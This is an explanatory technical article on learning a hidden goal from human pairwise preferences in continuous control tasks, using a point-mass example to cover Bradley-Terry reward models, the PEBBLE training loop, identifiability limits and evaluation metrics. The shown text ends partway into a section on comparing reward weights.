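# Inferring a hidden goal from human preference feedback in continuous control tasks

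## How can a goal be taught by comparisons?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a simulated body or a robot without a written formula for what it should do. A teacher, usually a person, watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one in each. A program fits a scoring function to these choices, and a trial-and-error learning algorithm trains the body or robot to score well. Many writers use the name interchangeably with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers also use to steer large language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the wider term, because it also includes ratings, corrections and advice in plain language.

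The method is easiest to follow when the goal is a place. The teacher knows this place, but the agent (the program that controls the body) cannot observe it, so it is called a hidden goal. The agent can learn about it only from the teacher's answers.

### A point in a square

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, built a task to test whether practice on other goals helps with a new one. A small mass slides around a square that contains a target, with coordinates running from −1 to 1 on both axes. They adapted the task from the point mass in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018), a collection of simulated physics tasks. In the original, the target is always at the centre, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for being inside it. Hejna and Sadigh moved the target around and tested their agents on one at (−0.75, 0.8), near the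 top left corner. The examples below use that target.

The *state* of the point mass is four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. An *action* is two numbers between −1 and 1, which push the mass along the two axes. Both vary smoothly, unlike the moves of a board game, and this is what makes the task one of *continuous control*, although the simulator advances time in small fixed steps. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent turns a state into an action. The *true reward*, which scores behaviour by the teacher's actual objective, is minus the distance to the target:

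$$r(s) = -\lVert p - g \rVert$$

where $p$ is the position of the mass and $g$ the target. The *return* is the reward summed over an episode, though most learning algorithms count later rewards slightly less. A mass that starts at the centre and never moves stands about 1.1 from the target, so an episode of 1,000 steps (the usual length in the Control Suite) brings a return of about −1,100. The best policy drives to the target as fast as it can and brakes there.

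The agent sees neither $g$ nor $r$. If it could see its reward, it could soon locate the target, because the distances from three points not on a line determine a point in the plane.

The original reward is zero over much of the square, so a program that compared clips by reward would have little basis for choosing between them. Hejna and Sadigh used the distance instead for this reason. In their version, the episode ends when the mass reaches the target, so an agent could in principle learn something about the target from where its episodes stop. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had met the same problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper that brought the method to deep learning, in tasks that stop when a robot falls over. They replaced the early endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the comparisons. A strict hidden-goal task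 would also continue the episode after the mass reaches the target. Hejna and Sadigh's rival methods all faced the same ending, so it undermines the comparison between those methods less than it undermines any claim that the answers were the only clue to the target.

The point mass is still in use. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) puts it in a maze of four rooms, with a goal at the centre of each room.

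### Why compare clips?

A teacher who knows the point mass's target could specify it with two coordinates, which would be faster than answering comparisons. The task is useful because the experimenter also knows the target and can check what the agent has inferred. The method's developers intended it for harder tasks. In OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot learns to do a backflip from answers to about 900 comparisons. Anyone can recognise a backflip, but it is not obvious what formula would reward one.

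Even opening a door is hard to capture in a reward function. Hejna and Sadigh point out that a reward given only once the door is open leaves the robot almost nothing to learn from. A reward that also credits partial progress has to combine the angle of the door and the distance to the handle into a single number. In practice, people guess and adjust. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) surveyed researchers about how they had chosen the reward functions for their published driving systems. Eight described the process, and all eight had tuned by trial and error until the learned policy looked satisfactory. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) still calls reward design a significant bottleneck.

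A hand-written reward can also fail without any sign in the scores. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, trained a simulated two-legged walker on the benchmark's own reward. The walker reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. A walker trained with 200 answers from a human teacher used both legs.

An alternative to comparisons is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. Kaufmann and colleagues list four problems with it: demonstrations do not reliably determine the reward, good ones are not always available, the learner struggles to do better than its demonstrator, and people often demonstrate something other than what they would want from a machine. A person could steer the point mass with a joystick but would find it much harder to steer a body with dozens of joints and no resemblance to a human one. The same person can still tell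 which of two clips of that body looks better.

The teacher could also give each clip a mark out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially in continuous control. In one continuous control experiment, a program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, but a network fitted to those totals still did much worse than one fitted to comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, where they had clipped the rewards, neither format was consistently better.

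Kharyal and colleagues argue against comparisons because a choice between two clips carries only one bit, and does not show how much better the winner was or whether either clip was any good. They prefer ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and their rating-based method matched or beat preference-based ones on simulated robot tasks. A three-way rating can indeed carry more information, about 1.6 bits, but only if raters mean the same thing by "good" throughout training. Kharyal and colleagues' own method has to let the categories shift, because raters adjust their standards as the agent improves. The main appeal of comparisons is that they need no fixed scale.

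### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues credit Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. with independently introducing preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Short clips came a year later, when Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, showed the teacher pairs of runs, often only ten steps long, that began in the same state. Their learner tried to infer a target policy rather than a reward. They assumed that the teacher prefers the run closer to what the target policy would have done from that state, and errs more often when the two runs are about equally close. Bayesian inference then turned the answers into a distribution over policies. The learner found the target policy on four small tasks, including swinging a two-link robot into a handstand and keeping a bicycle upright, though in these tests a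 program played the expert.

Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips but changed most of the rest. They fitted a neural network as the reward function and used reinforcement learning to find a policy. They hired contractors, who compared hundreds to thousands of pairs of clips per task. They did not assume that the body could be reset to any chosen state, so the two clips in a pair generally begin in different states.

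Moving from policies to rewards suits a hidden target. A reward function can assign a high value to the top left corner without specifying how to get there, and the agent can work out the route from wherever it is. But when clips start from different places, a person's choice between them can disagree with the true reward. A clip in which the mass sits idle near the target collects more reward than one in which it races towards the target from the far side, but a person might well choose the second.

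### From answers to a reward model

Call a stretch of behaviour $\sigma = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_k, a_k)$ a *segment*. A *reward model* $\hat r_\psi(s,a)$ is a function with adjustable parameters $\psi$, nearly always a neural network, that assigns a number to every state and action. Let $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ be the sums of those numbers over segments A and B. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the two sums to the chance that the teacher prefers A:

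$$P_\psi[A \succ B] = \frac{\exp \hat R_A}{\exp \hat R_A + \exp \hat R_B} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(\hat R_A - \hat R_B)\big)}$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. It is one half when the sums are equal, and it rises towards 1 along an S-shaped logistic curve as A's sum grows relative to the other. Wilson and colleagues used the normal curve for the same purpose. Elo ratings in chess apply the same idea, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

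To fit the model, one adjusts $\psi$ to make the teacher's actual answers as probable as possible. With $y = 1$ when the teacher chose A, $y = 0$ when the teacher chose B and $y = \tfrac12$ for a tie, this means minimising the cross-entropy loss over all the answers so far:

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\sum \Big[\, y \log P_\psi[A \succ B] + (1-y)\log\big(1 - P_\psi[A \succ B]\big) \Big]$$

Recent papers, *PrefO2O* (2026) among them, still use this formula and this loss.

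In an invented example, the mass in segment A moves from (−0.15, 0) towards the target at (−0.75, 0.8). In segment B it starts at (0.45, 0.8) and drifts right, away from the target. The reward model has had little training and happens to give higher rewards on the right-hand side.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, true reward | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| B, true reward | −1.2 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −3.9 |
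| A, reward model | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| B, reward model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

A teacher who follows the true reward picks A, since −2.4 is greater than −3.9. The reward model assigns this choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{0.8}) \approx 0.31$, for a loss of $-\log 0.31 \approx 1.17$. The loss has slope $P - 1 = -0.69$ with respect to $\hat R_A$ and $+0.69$ with respect to $\hat R_B$. So a step of gradient descent raises the predicted reward at all three states of A and lowers it at all three states of B. If the six predictions could change independently, a step of size 0.1 would raise the probability from 0.31 to about 0.40.

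Each answer pushes the predictions for every moment in a segment equally, because it doesn't indicate which moment decided the comparison. The predictions all come from one network with shared weights, so an answer about six states also shifts the predictions for neighbouring states, and a modest number of answers can fill in predictions for the whole square.

If the reward model had already matched the true reward, the probability would have been 0.82 and the push would have been smaller, at 0.18, but not zero. When a teacher never errs, the loss keeps falling as the gaps widen, so practitioners need some way to limit the fitting. Hejna and Sadigh stop once the model gets 95% of the answers right, and Christiano and colleagues penalise large weights.

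The formula assumes that a segment's appeal is a plain sum, so it makes no difference whether the good part comes first or last. It also assumes that the chance of an error falls toward zero as the gap in appeal grows, but someone who has stopped paying attention can get even an easy pair wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten is a coin flip, which replaces $P$ with $0.9P + 0.05$ and limits how far any single wrong answer can shift the model.

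### The training loop

Fitting the reward model is one part of a cycle. In PEBBLE, whose design many later systems follow, the cycle runs like this:

1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores every transition (state, action, next state and predicted reward) in a memory, the replay buffer.
2. At regular intervals the program cuts pairs of segments out of the buffer, either at random or by favouring pairs whose outcome the reward model finds hard to predict.
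3. The teacher answers.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.
5. It goes back through the buffer and replaces every stored reward with the refitted model's prediction.
6. The learning algorithm improves the policy on the relabelled transitions, and the agent goes back to acting.

The algorithm in the last step is usually *soft actor-critic*, which trains two kinds of network. The critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is trained to minimize the squared difference between $Q(s_t,a_t)$ and $r_t + \gamma \bar V(s_{t+1})$, which is the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ a little below 1. The actor, which is the policy, is trained to choose actions with high estimated returns, with a bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring.

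Soft actor-critic is *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from transitions that much older versions of the policy produced. This saves a great deal of simulation, but it is also why the fifth step, relabelling, is needed. Suppose the reward model at first favours the lower right corner of the square, and thousands of transitions go into the buffer with high rewards for heading there. Later answers correct the model, but the old rewards are still in the buffer, and a critic trained on them would keep sending the mass to the wrong corner. Relabelling works because only the rewards are out of date, and the transitions still correctly record how the mass moved.

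Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using *on-policy* algorithms, which learn from fresh experience and so handle a changing reward better, but need much more simulation. Lee, Smith and Abbeel tested their off-policy method on a four-legged walking task with and without relabelling, and found that relabelling made a large difference. Hejna and Sadigh get the same effect by scoring each batch of transitions when they draw it from the buffer.

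It helps to spread the questions across training, because an untrained agent jitters near its starting point, and comparing clips of jittering near the centre gives little information about the top left corner. As the policy improves, the mass visits new parts of the square, and the teacher can then correct the reward model's predictions there. When Christiano and colleagues asked all their questions at the beginning of training, the results were poor.

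### Who answers?

Most experiments replace the human with a *synthetic teacher*, a program that adds up the true reward over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. It provides answers immediately and without fatigue. Because the experimenters know the true reward, they can also measure how well the agent did, whereas with a person they would have to guess at the function behind the answers.

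*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that a perfect synthetic teacher is a poor imitation of a person, and builds a benchmark around imperfect ones. Its noisy teacher draws answers from the Bradley-Terry formula, with the true reward multiplied by a constant $\beta$. For segments A and B, whose true sums differ by 1.5, this teacher picks the worse segment 18% of the time when $\beta = 1$, about once in 1,800 tries when $\beta = 5$, and half the time when $\beta = 0$. The benchmark introduces one fault at a time. Other versions of the teacher give the wrong answer to one question in ten however easy it is, put more weight on the end of the clip, declare a tie when the sums are close, or skip the question when neither segment earns enough reward.

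In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers often hurt both of the algorithms they tested, while ties and refusals to choose did not. On a four-legged robot, a teacher who could decline to choose was more useful than a perfect one who always had to choose. So results from a perfect synthetic teacher are best read as showing what the method can do when the answers are free of mistakes.

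A more basic difference between a person and any of these programs is that a person judges only what is on the screen. Some robot benchmarks subtract reward for using large motor forces, which a viewer cannot see. Christiano and colleagues removed those terms from the true reward because human answers could not have reflected them. In the square, a synthetic teacher can distinguish two segments whose summed distances are 2.40 and 2.41, but they would look the same to a person.

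Vision-language models have recently become a third kind of teacher. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) run what they call the standard loop, including soft actor-critic, but GPT-5.6 Luna gives the answers. It is given still images of a simulated robot arm rather than clips, and it can rank three, four or five of them in one request. To learn from a ranking, they use the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices in which the best image is picked first, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With two images, this is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The best of their ranking set-ups reached a mean final success rate of 86%.

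## What can comparisons reveal about a goal, and what can they not?

The target could be anywhere in the square, and how much a series of answers narrows down its position depends on the assumptions about the reward built into the learner. Inference is easiest when those assumptions include that the reward falls with distance from some target, so that only the target's position has to be inferred.

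### Each answer cuts the square

Take the reward to be minus the *squared* distance, $r(s) = -\lVert p - g\rVert^2$. Squaring simplifies the algebra and does not change which of two points is closer to the target. Suppose the mass ends at $a$ in one clip and at $b$ in the other, and a teacher who judges only the end points prefers $a$. Then

$$\lVert a - g\rVert^2 < \lVert b - g\rVert^2$$

Multiplying out puts $\lVert g\rVert^2$ on both sides, where it cancels, and leaves

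$$2(a-b)\cdot g > \lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2$$

This inequality is linear in $g$, so its boundary is a straight line, the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining $a$ and $b$. The target lies on $a$'s side. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) uses the same inequality for recommender systems, where the hidden point is a user's ideal item.

*Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) explains that the bisectors between all pairs in a fixed collection of points divide the plane into cells, each corresponding to a different ranking of the points. Two targets in the same cell would produce identical answers to every question about that collection, so distinguishing them requires showing the teacher new clips.

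The boundary stays straight when the teacher adds up the reward over whole segments, provided that both have the same number of steps. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average positions in the two segments, and let $V_A$ and $V_B$ be the average squared distance of each segment's positions from their own average. Preferring A then means

$$2(\bar a-\bar b)\cdot g > \lVert \bar a\rVert^2 - \lVert \bar b\rVert^2 + V_A - V_B$$

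The boundary is perpendicular to the line joining the two segments' averages, but it shifts if one segment is more spread out than the other. For the invented segments A and B of the previous section, the answer "A" gives roughly $g_x + 0.78\,g_y < 0.50$, which removes a triangle at the top right, about 26% of the square. If the segments have unequal lengths, the $\lVert g\rVert^2$ terms no longer cancel and the boundary becomes a circle. With plain distance instead of squared distance, the boundary is curved for any segments longer than one step.

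### Five cuts towards the target

Here is a run of perfect answers about end points, with the target at (−0.75, 0.8):

| Preferred | Rejected | What follows | Share of the square left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) | $g_x < 0$ | 1/2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | $g_y > 0$ | 1/4 |
| (−0.75, 0.5) | (−0.25, 0.5) | $g_x < -0.5$ | 1/8 |
| (−0.75, 0.75) | (−0.75, 0.25) | $g_y > 0.5$ | 1/16 |
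| (−0.6, 0.9) | (−0.9, 0.6) | $g_x + g_y > 0$ | 1/32 |

The remaining region is a triangle with corners at (−1, 1), (−0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Its centre is only 0.09 from the target, partly by luck. A target near the corner (−1, 1) would have been 0.37 away.

Each of these questions halves the remaining area, but most others would be less informative. If the teacher now compared (0.5, 0) with (0.5, −0.5), the bisector would not cross the triangle, so the answer would add no information. In an illustration by Massimino and Davenport, all but four of the comparisons are redundant in this way.

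If the teacher sometimes makes mistakes, an answer makes the far side of the line less probable without ruling it out. *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons* (Canal, Massimino and colleagues, 2019) models this by applying the logistic function to the difference in squared distances. If every position in the square is equally likely at the start and the teacher makes Bradley-Terry errors with $\beta = 1$, the first answer in the table leaves the left half with 72% of the probability instead of all of it.

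### How many bits does a target take?

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information when yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the answer is certain to be right. Dividing the square into cells with sides of 0.1 gives 400 cells. Picking out one of them takes $\log_2 400 \approx 8.6$ bits, so the teacher has to give at least nine perfect answers.

Nine comparisons can be enough to find the target's cell among 400 if the target is at the centre of a cell and each question depends on the earlier answers, because a straight line can always split the remaining centres in half (or nearly, if the number is odd). More comparisons are needed if all the questions are fixed in advance, because nine straight lines divide a plane into at most 46 pieces, and it takes 28 lines to make 400. Massimino and Davenport use this kind of count to prove that the number of comparisons in a fixed list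 must grow at least in proportion to the number of coordinates divided by the permitted error.

Mistakes raise the numbers quickly. An answer that is right with probability $q$ carries at most

$$1 - h(q), \qquad h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits. For $q = 0.75$ this is 0.19 bit, so finding the cell takes at least 46 answers. At 90% accuracy the minimum is 17, and at 60% it is 298. These are lower limits, and no number of fallible answers makes the learner completely certain.

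Under the Bradley-Terry model, answers are most reliable when one clip ends much closer to the target than the other, but the learner could often have predicted those answers. Canal and colleagues therefore measure the information in an answer as the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the target. A good question has an answer that is hard for the learner to predict now but would be easy to predict if it knew the target.

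They also prove a limit on accuracy that holds for any way of choosing questions. Rescaled to this square, the limit is a root-mean-square error, averaged over all possible targets, of about 0.12 after five answers and 0.03 after nine. Halving the error takes at least as many answers as the target has coordinates, which is two in the square and three for a robot hand reaching for a point in space. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) contrasts comparisons with demonstrations, which show the learner an action at every step.

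### Why does a neural network need more answers?

The count of nine depends on knowing that the reward is a distance. The reward function then has only two unknowns, so an answer about two points in the bottom right corner can give a line that runs past the top left corner.

Without the assumption, each of the 400 cells can have a reward unrelated to its neighbours', so comparing two cells gives no information about the other 398. Even with perfect answers, finding the best cell takes at least 399 comparisons, because each of the others has to lose at least once. Ranking all the cells takes at least $\log_2(400!)$ comparisons, or nearly 2,900.

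A neural reward model falls between these cases. It has no built-in target, but because its weights are shared, each answer also affects its estimates for nearby cells. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an upper bound on the error of a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The bound grows with the complexity of the family of functions the learner can choose from, and when the compared pairs are poorly *connected*, meaning that two quite different functions in the family would predict nearly the same answers.

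Suppose the teacher only compares clips from the left half of the square with each other, and clips from the right half with each other. In a table of 400 rewards, we could then add 10 to every cell on the right without changing any predicted answer. A network would be less able to fit this shift, but only because it is biased toward smooth functions. The distance model could not represent the shift at all.

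An upper bound does not prove that a network needs so many answers, but their experiment suggests that fitting can be slow. They trained a small two-layer network on comparisons among 16 items whose true scores lay between −1 and 1. Its typical error in the scores was 0.24 after 128 answers and still 0.10 after 131,072. Noise is part of the reason, because the scores are so close together that even the easiest possible pair would draw a wrong answer 12% of the time.

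### What would unlimited answers leave open?

Even unlimited answers to every comparison would not fully determine the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward *partially identifiable* when several reward functions fit unlimited data equally well. They list the changes to a reward that leave the data the same, and ask which of those also leave the best policy the same. An ambiguity is harmless for training if every reward function that fits the data has the same best policies.

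Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal a constant added to the reward. Adding $c$ at every step raises the total reward of any $k$-step segment by $ck$, so both segments gain the same amount and the teacher's answer doesn't change. Comparing segments of different lengths would determine the constant. An extreme version would ask the teacher whether one more step of some behaviour is better than nothing, which reveals whether its reward is above zero. Skalse and colleagues allow such questions in their analysis, but the usual training loop compares segments of equal length.

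If the teacher never errs, doubling the reward changes none of the answers, so comparisons can't reveal the reward's scale. If the teacher makes Bradley-Terry errors, doubling the reward makes them less frequent. For segments A and B with $\beta = 1$, the share of wrong choices falls from 18% to 5%. A learner can therefore infer the scale from the error rate, but only if it knows the teacher's $\beta$, because the Bradley-Terry formula contains only the product of $\beta$ and the reward.

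Scaling the reward never changes the best policy, but it does change what soft actor-critic learns. Halving the reward without halving the bonus for randomness makes the trained policy move more randomly around the target.

Error-free answers rank the segments but don't show how much better one is than another. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can hide the best action. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one is equally likely to earn a prize or lose 10. An error-free teacher prefers the prize to the safe outcome, and the safe outcome to the loss, whether the prize is 11 or 9. But the risky action earns +0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the teacher's answers can't show which action is better.

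The point mass task involves no such gambles, since the same push in the same state always has the same effect. But Knox and colleagues show that the problem also arises without chance. Suppose a shortcut takes one step with a reward of −10, and a detour takes two steps with a reward of −4 each. The detour is better, but if its steps had a reward of −6 each, the shortcut would be better. A teacher who compares single steps would give the same answers in both cases. Knox and colleagues construct similar examples for segments of any fixed length.

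A teacher whose errors follow the right pattern therefore reveals more than one who makes no errors. Skalse and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry answers about segments of every length determine the reward at every step that can occur. They stress that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data. In the gambling example, a Bradley-Terry teacher would prefer safety to the prize about once in 60,000 answers if the prize were 11, and once in 8,100 if it were 9. No experiment could realistically ask enough questions to tell the two prizes apart.

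People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, so response times are another clue to its strength. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses such clues to rank comparisons by preference strength, and learns from this ranking as well as from the choices. In tests with simulated response times, it needed 61–83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to perform equally well.

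**Shaping.** Let $\Phi$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. *Potential shaping* changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ into

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Without discounting, the extra terms cancel along a segment until only $\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$ is left. Over a complete episode, under the conditions that Skalse and colleagues set, only the starting term remains. No policy can affect it, so the best policy stays the same.

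In the square, setting $\Phi$ to −5 times the distance to the target adds a bonus of 5 for every unit of progress towards it. A clip in which the mass sits 0.3 from the target for three steps scores −0.9 with or without the bonus. In a second clip, the mass starts 1.4 away and moves to 1.2, then 1.0, then 0.8. That clip scores −3.0 without the bonus and 0 with it. A teacher who values progress would choose the second clip and one who values position would choose the first, though both want the agent to learn the same behaviour.

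Comparisons of short clips can reveal shaping because the clips start and end in different states, whereas comparisons of complete episodes from the same starting state cannot. Short clips are therefore more informative for learning the reward itself, but missing the shaping does no harm if the aim is only to find the best policy.

No clip can show a movement that is impossible in the environment, so the answers place no limit on the reward the network predicts for it. This is harmless until the environment changes. If a wall had closed off the top left corner during training, the network's reward predictions for that corner would be guesses, and the agent could act on them once the wall was removed.

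| Change to the reward | When comparisons cannot detect it | Does the best policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Same constant added at every step | Segments have equal length | Only if behaviour affects when the episode ends |
| Multiplication by a positive number | Answers are error-free, or $\beta$ is unknown | No |
| Gaps resized, order of segments kept | Answers are error-free | Sometimes |
| Potential shaping | Teacher compares complete episodes from one starting state | No |
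| New rewards for impossible steps | Always | No, unless the environment changes |

### When a constant keeps the agent away from the goal

Adding a constant to the reward at every step changes every policy's return by the same amount if episodes have a fixed length. If an episode ends when the agent reaches the target, a positive constant rewards the agent for each step of delay.

Suppose the true reward is $-\lVert p - g\rVert$ and the learned reward is too high by 1 everywhere, so that $\hat r = 1 - \lVert p - g\rVert$. Under the learned reward, a mass that hovers 0.1 from the target receives 0.9 per step, or 900 over 1,000 steps. If it enters the target, the episode ends and it receives nothing more. Under the true reward, hovering gives −0.1 per step, so the mass does better by entering and ending the episode. Both rewards predict the same preferences between clips of equal length, but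 an agent trained on the learned reward would learn to wait outside the target. Hejna and Sadigh's version of the point mass task ends on arrival, so this failure is possible there in principle.

Knox and colleagues give the same warning with a small grid on which each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal. If each step gives +1 instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. In their experiments on grids where episodes could end early, the usual summed-reward model performed extremely badly without a correction, whether the preferences came from synthetic teachers or people.

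Imitation learning has a related problem, because the reward often comes from a classifier trained to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. One common formula makes that reward always positive, and *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) reports agents that kept collecting it without attempting the task. A formula that is always negative cannot reward an agent for staying alive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that even an ideal classifier, which rewards only the expert's actions, can make going round in circles worth more than finishing the task.

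The simplest fix is to run every episode for the same number of steps, as Christiano and colleagues did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes another, which is to add empty steps after an episode ends, with the reward fixed at zero. If a constant $c$ is then added to the reward for ordinary steps, a ten-step segment with four empty steps gains $6c$, while one with none gains $10c$. The constant no longer cancels when the two segments are compared, so the teacher's answers can determine it. In that paper's experiments, adding the empty steps had a large effect on the learned policies.

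### What does the fit recover when people break the model?

The Bradley-Terry model makes the strong assumption that the odds of a teacher's choices multiply, which real answers may not satisfy. For example, if the teacher prefers A to B at odds of 3 to 1, and B to C at 3 to 1, the model implies that the teacher prefers A to C at 9 to 1.

Pukdee and colleagues work out what the standard fitting procedure finds in that case. Write $p$ for the actual probability that the teacher prefers A to B, and $\hat p$ for the fitted model's probability. With unlimited data, minimising the cross-entropy loss is equivalent to minimising the average of

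$$p\log\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}$$

over the pairs in the data. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities agree and grows as they separate. So if the teacher's choices do fit the model, and the network is flexible enough, the fit recovers the correct probabilities for the compared pairs. If they do not, it finds the closest probabilities that the model can express, and pairs that appear more often in the data count for more.

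An invented example shows how much that weighting can matter. Suppose a teacher attends to a different feature in each pair and prefers clip A to clip B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these circular preferences. If the three pairs appear equally often, the best fit gives all three clips the same score. If the teacher's preferences stay the same but the pair A and B appears four times as often as each of the others, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It gives A a 57% chance of being preferred to C, although the teacher prefers A to C only 30% of the time.

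The theorem holds for any family of scoring functions, including the sums of step rewards used in continuous control. If a person judges clips mainly by how they end, the fitted reward will therefore be the sum of step rewards that best imitates those judgments on the clips in the data. That sum may be a poor guide to other kinds of clips.

More answers do not remove the mismatch between a teacher's probabilities and a Bradley-Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by altering a synthetic teacher's probabilities so that no Bradley-Terry model could match them, while keeping the best-fitting scores the same. After 131,072 answers, the network came about as close to those scores as it did with an unaltered teacher, but its predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered teacher.

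## How can one tell whether the goal was recovered?

The simplest test on the point mass task is to run the trained agent and measure how far the mass ends up from the target. A mass starting at the centre is about 1.1 from the target, so a policy that reliably stops it 0.05 away has evidently learned where the target is.

The final distance does not measure the route, so a mass that moves around for 900 steps before reaching the target scores as well as one that goes straight there. A large final distance may mean that the reward model is wrong about the target, or that it is right but the learning algorithm failed to find a policy that gets there. To tell which, an experimenter can search the square for the position with the highest predicted reward and measure its distance from the target. This only works when the goal is a position, so it cannot be used for a goal such as a backflip.

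### How well does the trained agent do?

The true return covers the whole episode and can score any goal for which the experimenter has a reward function. Raw returns are hard to interpret without reference points, so it helps to rescale them:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi_{\text{full}}) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

Here $J$ is the average true return, $\hat\pi$ is the policy trained on the reward model, $\pi_{\text{random}}$ acts at random and $\pi_{\text{full}}$ is a policy trained on the true reward. Suppose the random policy has a return of −1,100 and the fully trained one −40. A policy that holds the mass 0.1 from the target loses another 0.1 on nearly all 1,000 steps, so its return is about −140 and its normalised return 0.91. If −40 is the best possible return, this policy's regret is about 100.

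Scores can exceed 1 when agents trained on a learned reward outperform those trained on the true one. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022), agents steered through a field of bouncing balls to a goal, and the true reward came only on arrival. Agents trained on that reward averaged 9.6. Agents trained on a reward model fitted to comparisons averaged 10.8, and agents that also received a shaping bonus for progress averaged 12.0. The true reward was probably too sparse to learn from efficiently, so the "fully trained" agent was a poor upper reference.

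Return also tests the reward model and the learning algorithm together. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward model gets a bad score if the algorithm fails to optimise it, and that a bad one can get a perfect score. For example, if a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model has learned the order A, C, B, the agent still goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

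Gleave and colleagues' experiments include a case of the second kind. A point mass had to get around a wall to a goal, and an adversarial method learned a reward from demonstrations while training a policy. In two versions of the method, these policies earned about −5, as good as policies trained on the true reward. When they trained new policies from scratch on the same two reward models, the returns fell to −27 and −31. The models had apparently been reasonable only for the moves that the first policies made.

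### Why can accuracy mislead?

Preference accuracy can be measured without training a policy. The experimenter sets some comparisons aside and counts how many the reward model ranks the same way as the true reward.

In an invented example on a line, the true goal is at 0.2 and the test clips end at five positions. One reward model has its goal at 0.05 and another at 0.3. The table gives the distance from each position to each goal.

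| Position | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True goal, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Estimate, 0.05 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Estimate, 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The five positions make ten pairs. The estimate of 0.05 ranks all ten the same way as the true goal. The estimate of 0.3 is closer to the true goal (0.1 away instead of 0.15), but it ranks 0.5 above 0 and 1 above −0.5, so its accuracy is only 80%. Both of those pairs have their midpoint at 0.25, which lies between the true goal and the estimate. Any estimate between 0 and 0.25 would score 100%.

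The two mistakes are on the pairs whose true distances are closest. The distances differ by only 0.1 in those two pairs and by at least 0.4 in every other pair. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, however close the pair, so it depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Without those two pairs, both estimates would score 100%. A model can also rank nearly every test pair correctly and still train a bad policy.

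### Comparing weights

Some learners assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. An experimenter who knows the true weights $w$ can compare them with the fitted weights $\hat w$ through the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

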